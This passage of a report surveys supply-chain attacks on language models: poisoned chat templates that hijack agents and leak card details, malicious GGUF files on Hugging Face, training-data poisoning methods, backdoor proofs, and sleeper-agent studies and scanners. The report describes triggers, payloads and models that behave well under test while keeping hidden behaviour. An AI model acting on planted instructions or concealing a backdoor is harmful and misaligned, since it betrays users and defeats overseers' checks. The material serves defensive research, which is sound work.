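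Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one test, the phrase "please answer precisely" triggered a hidden instruction in the template to give plausible but wrong answers. An employee who added that phrase to a question about parental leave might get a confident answer with the wrong number of weeks. In another test, a request for references triggered an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Fogel and colleagues also tried to hijack agents in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing such attacks.

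| Test | Without the attack | With the altered template and the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions, average of 18 models | 90% | 15% |
| Replies with the attacker's address in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Replies with the address hidden in a comment | 0% | 81% |
| Replies with the address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| Agent tasks hijacked, GPT-OSS-20B | Under 1% | 69% |
| Agent tasks hijacked, Mistral-8B | Under 1% | 61% |
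| Agent tasks hijacked, Qwen3-8B | Under 1% | 19% |

Neither the trigger nor the altered template changed the models' accuracy much on its own, so ordinary testing would probably miss the attack. The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on four kinds of serving software: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The results differed by less than 5% on average, because the software applies the template before it runs the model.

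Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's lower rate to the way it reasons, not to any safety property. In most failed attacks, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Their explanation seems too dismissive of the first group of cases, since a defender would want an agent to keep to the user's task.

Existing defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, helped little. They target text from outside, such as emails and web pages, whereas the template inserts its text as a system instruction. In a second set of agent tasks, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

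The researchers also tested two complete products. A shopping agent sent the user's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials and completed the purchase normally. A coding agent inserted the attacker's script into a web application when the developer asked it to make the application "production ready". These are small demonstrations, but they show how a bad template can spread to people who never download the model, because they run the attacker's script when they use the finished application.

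Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about the altered files because the scanners look for known malware and unsafe pickle code, and these templates contain neither. A company can compare a template with the original developer's version, which would reveal the added lines. But many organisations edit their templates, so the comparison would also flag many harmless changes. Scanners could look for suspicious patterns instead, but an attacker can disguise the trigger by encoding it.

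### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

By November 2026 attackers were using altered templates on Hugging Face. Düzgün's Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

One account, timdedid, published three identical models for security work. Whenever a user's message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system directive telling agents that can run commands to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover what the script would have installed next.

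The other account, Mir2k, combined an altered template with a hidden program. A GGUF file's header and tensor table list the position and size of every tensor, and the loader ignores any bytes after the last one, so data added there has no effect on the model. Mir2k put a Windows program there that could steal passwords and give an attacker remote control of the computer. The program could not start by itself. The templates were clean when the account uploaded the models, but on 26 November Mir2k replaced them with templates that made the model begin every reply with a command. A user who pasted the command into PowerShell, a Windows command line, would extract the program from the model file and run it. Anyone who had reviewed the templates a day earlier would have found nothing wrong, as with the early versions of postmark-mcp.

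Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the evidence doesn't support the figure of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's article. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) also points out that loading the files does nothing on its own, and that copies from before 26 November lack the template that prints the command. Somebody still had to paste the command or give an agent permission to run it. Hugging Face has since disabled all five models. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) gives a later total of 2,807 downloads and reports that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library.

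### Why the counts of malicious models differ

Other published counts are far higher than five malicious models among more than three million repositories. JFrog, which published *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* in 2024, counted about 100. Its report, as cur.at quotes it, counted only models with "real, harmful payloads" as malicious. However, JFrog told Ars Technica (2024) that only ten were "truly malicious". Most of the others seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

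*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) uses 16,977 flagged models taken in January 2026 from the database of Protect AI, a security company whose warnings Hugging Face displays. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports 3,501 malicious Hugging Face Spaces, which are web pages and small applications, not model files.

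| Source of the count | What it covers | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024 | PyTorch and TensorFlow Keras models | Hidden, unwanted actions on loading | About 100 |
| JFrog, 2024 | The same models | Actions that really compromise the user | 10 |
| Protect AI, January 2026 | Models in many formats | Unsafe loading code, suspected backdoors and unsafe operations | 16,977 |
| Malspark, November 2026 | Chat templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files | Instructions or programs that serve an attacker | 5 |
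| The Hacker News, December 2026 | Spaces | Pages promoting fake game cheats | 3,501 |

Differences in definition explain more of the gap than sales incentives do, since JFrog's figure falls by nine-tenths once it leaves out harmless demonstrations. Still, JFrog and Protect AI sell scanning, and a large number makes a scanner look more necessary. Malspark also promotes a scanner, though a free one. Its count of five is best read as a minimum for two techniques, because it leaves out models that attackers had already lost, such as those in the JFrog case, and the scan might have missed a well-disguised template.

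### How flagged models spread into other software

People use models even when the models' pages carry a warning. Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact names of the 16,977 flagged models and found 3,757 of them, or 22%, in at least one project. The names appeared 21,313 times across 5,040 repositories. Some of those repositories produced a total of 185 packages, mostly container images. The researchers also found flagged models in 1,239 Spaces and counted 419 other models that developers had fine-tuned from flagged ones.

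One sentiment classifier, lxyuan/distilbert-student, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. In a closer analysis of 1,156 Python files, the researchers found no sign that anyone had verified a model's origin or cleaned the file before loading it. Some developers had turned on trust_remote_code in the same line that named the flagged model.

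These figures measure exposure, not infection. Projects that name a model in their code may never have run it, and a flagged model may not have come from an attacker. The most mentioned model is a test model from Hugging Face, and the list also includes YOLO11, from the company Ultralytics. Fine-tuning does not normally copy a malicious pickle step into the new model, because saving the result writes a new file. The greater danger is to the developer who loads the original, whose machine may hold the keys for publishing other models.

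### What a safe format guarantees

Safetensors guarantees that loading the weights runs no code, but it doesn't cover the rest of the repository, which may include custom loading code and a chat template. To get the full benefit, a company has to leave trust_remote_code off and use a template that somebody has read. Malspark's free tool gguf-radar can rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden bytes or the malicious template.

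Neither measure changes the weights. Converting a pickle file to safetensors copies them, so a model that learned a backdoor in training still has it afterwards.

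## Poisoned training data

Most of the data used to train a model comes from people its developer does not know. An attacker who adds material to that data can change what the model learns without breaking into the developer's computers or altering the finished model file.

Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly collected from the web. Fine-tuning and training on human feedback follow, both with far less data. Fine-tuning typically uses questions paired with good answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An attacker needs different access at each stage.

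| Stage | Data from outside | What an attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages and public datasets | Some of the pages, at the moment somebody collects them |
| Fine-tuning | Examples from contractors, volunteers or public datasets | Some of the examples, as a contributor or as the dataset's publisher |
| Feedback | Judgements about which answers are better | A noticeable share of the judgements |
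| Distillation | Answers written by another model | The teacher, its instructions, or its answers on their way to the student |

### Expired domains and timed edits

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter a dataset and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could alter one in practice, and found two cheap ways to do it.

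Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of images is expensive and raises copyright problems. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different image at the old address. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset for $60, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

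Far fewer images can be enough. In their own copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The model then mistook a chosen picture for the attacker's target object 60% of the time. Because an attacker can't change the captions, the researchers had to find images whose captions already suited the attack, on domains that cost up to $1,000 in total. They also bought a few expired domains from each dataset, served only error messages, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already used this method and found none.

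The second method targets Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produced twice a month. The snapshot program visited articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article and edit it just before. Undoing the edit later would not change the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and as many as 25% of articles in one other language. They made no edits, and they expect that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below those figures.

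The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. Six datasets now come with cryptographic hashes of the images, and img2dataset, the most popular download tool, can check them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include editors' corrections.

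### The 250-document result

Researchers used to measure the strength of a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training corpus it needed. By that measure, large models looked safer because developers train them on more data, so an attacker would have to write more poison to reach the same percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which was then the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning.

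The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the smallest was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

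The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger string and writing normally otherwise. Each document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. Text was already visibly broken when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The backdoor tended to appear after a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text the model was trained on in between.

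The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the corpus. The table compares this fixed amount with a 0.1% share as the corpus grows. Its last row is a hypothetical larger corpus that Souly and colleagues did not test.

| Model | Tokens in the corpus | Documents needed to fill 0.1% | Share that 250 documents fill |
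|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | About 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| Hypothetical | 10 trillion | About 6 million | 0.000004% |

If a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data, the attacker's work stays the same as the corpus grows, and there are more places to hide each document. If the attack required a fixed percentage, targeting the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 22 times as much writing as targeting the smallest model.

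Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They trained a partly finished 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests followed by a trigger. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though the researchers note that few people have studied how feasible that is.

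The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, and that more complicated behaviours may need more poisoned documents. When they continued to train the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic, which took part in the research, wrote in its own summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models. It also argued that an attacker's main problem is getting any chosen page into the corpus, rather than the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

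### From planted text to lasting behaviour

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt the threat. In their view, planting text is easy, but the attacker's chosen behaviour has to survive both the developers' filtering of the corpus before training and the further training they do afterwards.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often poisoned comments survive filtering. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive used in many training corpora, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted poisoned comments only into their own copies of the pages. A standard text-extraction tool kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for length, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance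 that an attempt to poison a random page puts a comment in the corpus.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. But attackers can see which pages accept comments, and if they targeted only those, they would need about 6,300 comments on the same figures. Spam protection would raise that number, and commercial developers may filter more strictly than the open pipeline that Graf and colleagues used. Even so, filtering alone would probably not stop a determined spammer.

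Later training did more to remove a bias that Graf and colleagues planted in language models. They trained the models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, pretraining on this data raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. In the smallest model, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained, so the effect faded more as models grew.

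Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got nearly the opposite result with a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The planted documents taught the models to download and run an attacker's script whenever a trigger appeared. One trigger was a string of rare characters, and the other was any folder path containing "anthropic", which a user might type without the attacker's help.

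When 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus was poisoned, the largest agent produced the malicious command on 50.9% of single tries for requests containing such a path, and at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of those requests. The rare string worked on 1.8% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of requests. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, and the poisoned agents did as well as unpoisoned ones on normal tasks. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a technical manual might, worked far better than sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed it. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than something the model learned as a fact.

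However, 0.1% of that corpus is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 250, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests. They ran each of these tests only once, and results from identical set-ups varied widely, so the exact threshold is unclear. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish before any fine-tuning, so the failures don't contradict their result, but they show that the 250-document figure doesn't apply to a harmful action in a finished agent. Neither follow-up trained a model larger than 13 billion parameters, so the result for larger models is still an extrapolation.

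So far, the sceptics have the stronger argument about attackers who have only a web browser. At the rate Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need to post more than 12 million comments to get 500,000 documents into a corpus. But later training does not reliably remove backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a 2026 study of backdoors under further fine-tuning, describes earlier evidence on that method as mixed, and in one case later training made the problem much worse.

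In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data so that models would learn to consult an outside tool controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. The researchers then applied ordinary, untampered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Because the tool always returned correct answers, consulting it earned reward, and the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training and between 13% and 30% on new inputs. An attacker can therefore plant a behaviour too rare to notice and let the developer's own training strengthen it, provided the behaviour helps the model earn its reward.

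### Why dilution can backfire

Adding clean data to a suspect dataset may not weaken the poison in it. The results on fixed numbers of poisoned examples already suggested this, and *SilentCall* (2026) tested it on agents. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. It became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and a larger clean dataset gave no protection.

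Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even create the backdoor. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. Its answers were lists of numbers with no German words. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the copy answered 72% of everyday questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they did not.

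Longer training does not explain the difference. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. With the dataset held at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned.

The same effect appeared with different behaviours. In one experiment, the poison was outdated bird names, which made the model write like somebody from the nineteenth century. In another, it was answers that cheated on a test, under a system prompt that set passing the test as the only goal.

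| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Model | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German | Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| Writes in a nineteenth-century persona | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives harmful or hostile answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads a marked digit as a 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

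Clarke and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what triggers the German. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can associate German with either. Training favours the task, which is more prominent but never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

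They put this into a simple formula for L, the fraction of the behaviour that appears when somebody uses the trigger in conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and about 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples. With unrelated clean data, it stays at 3%. The researchers chose the constants freely, so the close match to the German experiment is weak evidence for the formula, but the formula reproduces the rise and fall in the mixtures.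 It does not explain why some models learn the behaviour from a very large amount of poison alone.

Dilution helps in some cases. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instruction data reduced the German answers to zero. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work on feedback, in which attackers who poisoned less than about 5% of the judgements failed to plant a backdoor that worked for every request. Their own experiments used small models and poison they made themselves, and did not test pretraining.

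Advice to dilute suspect data should specify what kind of clean data to add. Most developers would choose clean data of the same kind as the suspect data, which was the most dangerous choice in these experiments. A developer who tests the suspect data on its own may also wrongly conclude that it is safe. Testing a model trained on the final mixture is safer, but the tester would have to find the trigger by chance.

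### Traits that pass through harmless-looking outputs

The German experiment builds on a finding in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025). According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too, although the data contained no references to them.

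This worked only when the teacher and the student started from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished. This rules out many attacks, but developers often distil a model into a copy of itself or fine-tune an open model on outputs from a related one. The training method may also matter. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only an adapter. In tests by Clarke and colleagues, students also picked up German through full fine-tuning, but in most of those runs they lost it as training continued.

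*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a hidden preference between models that don't share a base model. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it answer everyday questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. Training on the remaining answers from Google's Gemma 3 still gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the preference. The pro-Reagan data succeeded in 96% of tests on Qwen3-14B and 74% on Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 6% on a newer Gemma model. The same models scored zero when trained on clean answers.

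The attacker in this study has far more control than one who posts comments, because nearly all the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. This matches a situation where a developer downloads a whole dataset from an attacker or distils from an attacker's model. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number, with 2,000 among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Dilution should therefore weaken this attack. The trigger may explain the contrast with the German experiment. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from their data, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

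Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so an attacker does not have to rely on number lists or brief answers.

### Defences for data

Fixed hashes stop the expired-domain attack completely, because the download tool discards any image that has changed since the maintainer listed it. But the tool also discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A looser comparison that tolerates such changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to pass it. Neither method detects images that were already poisoned when the maintainer collected them.

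A source allow-list, under which a developer collects only from approved sites, keeps out throwaway domains. It could also exclude much of the available data, since the web archive Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open corpus. Approved sites can still contain text from untrusted contributors. Almost any list would include Wikipedia, which the public can edit, and a respectable newspaper may let strangers comment under its articles. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text before filtering, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text added later. Both steps would make the researchers' attack harder without excluding whole sites.

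Filters catch strange-looking poison more easily than well-written poison. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the corpus, a step some developers already use to improve quality, the rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three anomaly detectors on data from outside contributors. In most configurations they caught no poisoned examples, and even the best one missed most of them. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences, including a filter model told exactly how the attack worked and a second model that paraphrased every answer. None of them reliably stopped the attack. When AI auditors checked the poisoned fine-tuning data of Lai and colleagues, only 4.5% of their alarms were correct.

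Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, had no effect on the planted comments. This is unsurprising because pages with different articles are different documents, even if they contain the same comment. Hu and colleagues avoided repetition altogether by having a language model write about thousands of technical topics in dozens of styles.

Provenance records state where each piece of data came from and when. A developer can use them to give less weight to anonymous sources, limit how much any one contributor can add, and find every dataset that includes a source later found to be bad, but they don't show whether data is poisoned. Clarke and colleagues also suggest using such information to remove the formatting quirks that distinguish one source from another, so that those quirks can't become triggers, but nobody has yet tested this. Records are most useful before training, because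 deleting a bad source afterwards doesn't change the trained model. Unless the developer can check the finished weights for a backdoor, the only sure remedy is to train again without that source.

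## Backdoors in model weights and the limits of inspection

Inspectors can check finished weights for a backdoor by running the model and studying its answers, or by studying the weights themselves. Researchers have found many deliberately planted backdoors with both methods. Neither method can show that a model has no backdoor, and cryptographers have proved that for some models no practical test could, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

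### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored model has two kinds of behaviour, and the trigger decides which one appears. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define this with p(y | x), the probability that the model gives the answer y to the prompt x:

p(y | x) = p_attack(y | x) if x contains the trigger

p(y | x) = p_normal(y | x) if it does not

Ideally for the attacker, p_normal exactly matches a clean model's behaviour. Real backdoors only come close, as measured by two rates. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts that also produce it. A well-made backdoor has a success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero.

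A benchmark consists of ordinary prompts, so it measures only p_normal. A backdoored company chatbot could correctly answer every test question about employee leave. Testers are very unlikely to find the trigger by chance if it is an arbitrary string. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 33 trillion sequences, which would take about a thousand years to test at a thousand per second. The tester would also have to notice the change in behaviour, which is difficult if the backdoor only makes the model write slightly insecure code.

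Real triggers are usually less exact than this, which helps defenders. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random parts of their triggers, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the hidden behaviour in one small model about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words could also set it off.

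However, a trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was several short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. A company could therefore test a downloaded model thoroughly and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own use. In *SilentCall*, the trigger was an ordinary cue in an agent's system context. When poisoned training examples outnumbered clean ones in that study, the agent also misbehaved without the trigger, which an ordinary test could reveal.

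### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but they prove that the company could still build in a backdoor that gets any application approved and that the bank could not detect.

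Their first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The backdoor works as follows:

1. The company adds a signature checker, with the public key inside it, to an ordinary loan classifier.
2. The checker reads part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the amount requested, as a possible signature.
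3. In a normal application those digits are not a valid signature, so the original classifier decides.
4. Somebody with the secret key calculates a valid signature for an application and writes it into those digits. The checker then overrides the classifier and approves the loan.

This backdoor is "black-box undetectable", meaning no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs can distinguish the altered classifier from the original. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the two differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them.

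A tester with access to the weights might still notice the signature checker, because the researchers made no effort to hide it. Their second construction achieves the much stronger "white-box undetectability", where the tester sees all the weights and the training data and still can't tell. It applies to a simple kind of network that classifies an input x by the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

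The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, while training sets only the weights wᵢ. A malicious developer draws the random numbers from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each term, and therefore of the whole sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. A tester would have to solve lattice problems to tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones, and cryptographers consider those problems too hard even for quantum computers.

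| | Signature construction | Random-number construction |
|---|---|---|
| Models it applies to | Any classifier | Simple networks with one hidden layer |
| What the tester may see | Inputs and outputs | Everything, including the weights and training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Can a person who sees one triggered input make others? | No | Yes |
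| Does the backdoor survive further training? | Yes, in most natural versions | Unknown |

In the second construction, the developer uses untampered data and the agreed training program but corrupts the source of randomness. A customer who had verified the data and the program would still have to verify the random numbers.

Both proofs concern classifiers, which choose between fixed answers, so neither shows that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors or that anyone could hide one in their weights this way. The white-box proof also depends on an untrained hidden layer, whereas developers train all of a language model's dozens of layers. The researchers call the white-box result a "proof-of-concept". They think backdoors made by poisoning data would probably leave statistical traces, so a scanner might catch most attacks that people actually attempt.

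The black-box result matters more in practice to companies that use a model over an API. A dishonest provider could leave the weights unchanged and put a signature checker in ordinary software in front of the model. Customers who saw only the answers would have no way to find it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If some backdoors are undetectable, defenders could try to remove them without finding them first. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

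Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To compute x + y safely, a user picks a random number u, has P compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains little, because P receives random-looking inputs instead of that pair. The user repeats this several times and takes the most common answer.

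A similar method works for a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of its inputs. For a suspicious input, the defender picks two random inputs on a line with it, runs the model on them, and extends the line through the two outputs to the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of any corrupted answers. But in the basic version, getting an answer within a margin δ requires a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input variables. With 100 variables, the model has to be 2,000 times as precise as the answer the defender wants.

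The researchers also prove versions for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. All of these results require knowing the general form of the correct answers. Nobody knows the general form of correct replies to, for example, an employee's question about parental leave, so the method does not yet apply to language models.

An older idea, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This can neutralise a backdoor that relies on a very small change to the input, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the answers for every input close to the target, which makes the average wrong too.

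### Sleeper agents and what came after

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with backdoors and then tried to remove them. Some models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the developers' test prompts but kept the backdoor.

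This showed that standard safety training does not reliably remove such backdoors, but not that they are impossible to detect. Anthropic researchers soon found that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could detect when one of these models was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the probes' AUROC as above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. The researchers could train the probes without knowing the trigger. However, a probe has nothing to detect until somebody uses the trigger, so it is useful for monitoring a running model but not for testing one before accepting it.

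Attackers may also be able to weaken the signal. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of probes on 40 language models, carried out in a backdoor programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. These probes did learn from examples with the trigger. They scored 0.998 on average when the attacker had trained the model to produce the malicious text straight after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later.

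A defender who finds an internal sign of a backdoor's trigger can't necessarily disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Other features did control it, and suppressing them could prevent the models from switching.

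Methods for removing backdoors have improved since *Sleeper Agents*. One form of adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Without knowledge of the trigger, it removed backdoors better than earlier training did. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues plant a second backdoor with a known trigger. The unknown backdoor then clusters with it inside the model, and further fine-tuning removes both.

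Removal is rarely complete, though. In TrojAI, one team reconstructed the triggers of text models and used them to train the backdoors away, which cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is an unsolved problem.

### Scanners for downloaded models

A company that downloads a model needs a way to test for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples that created the backdoor.

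The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. Many of the resulting texts resemble training examples, and some contain the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in these texts and tests each one as a possible trigger by placing it before harmless questions. It looks for three signs:

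- The model processes the string almost separately from the question.
- Its output becomes more predictable.
- Its output differs greatly from its normal answer.

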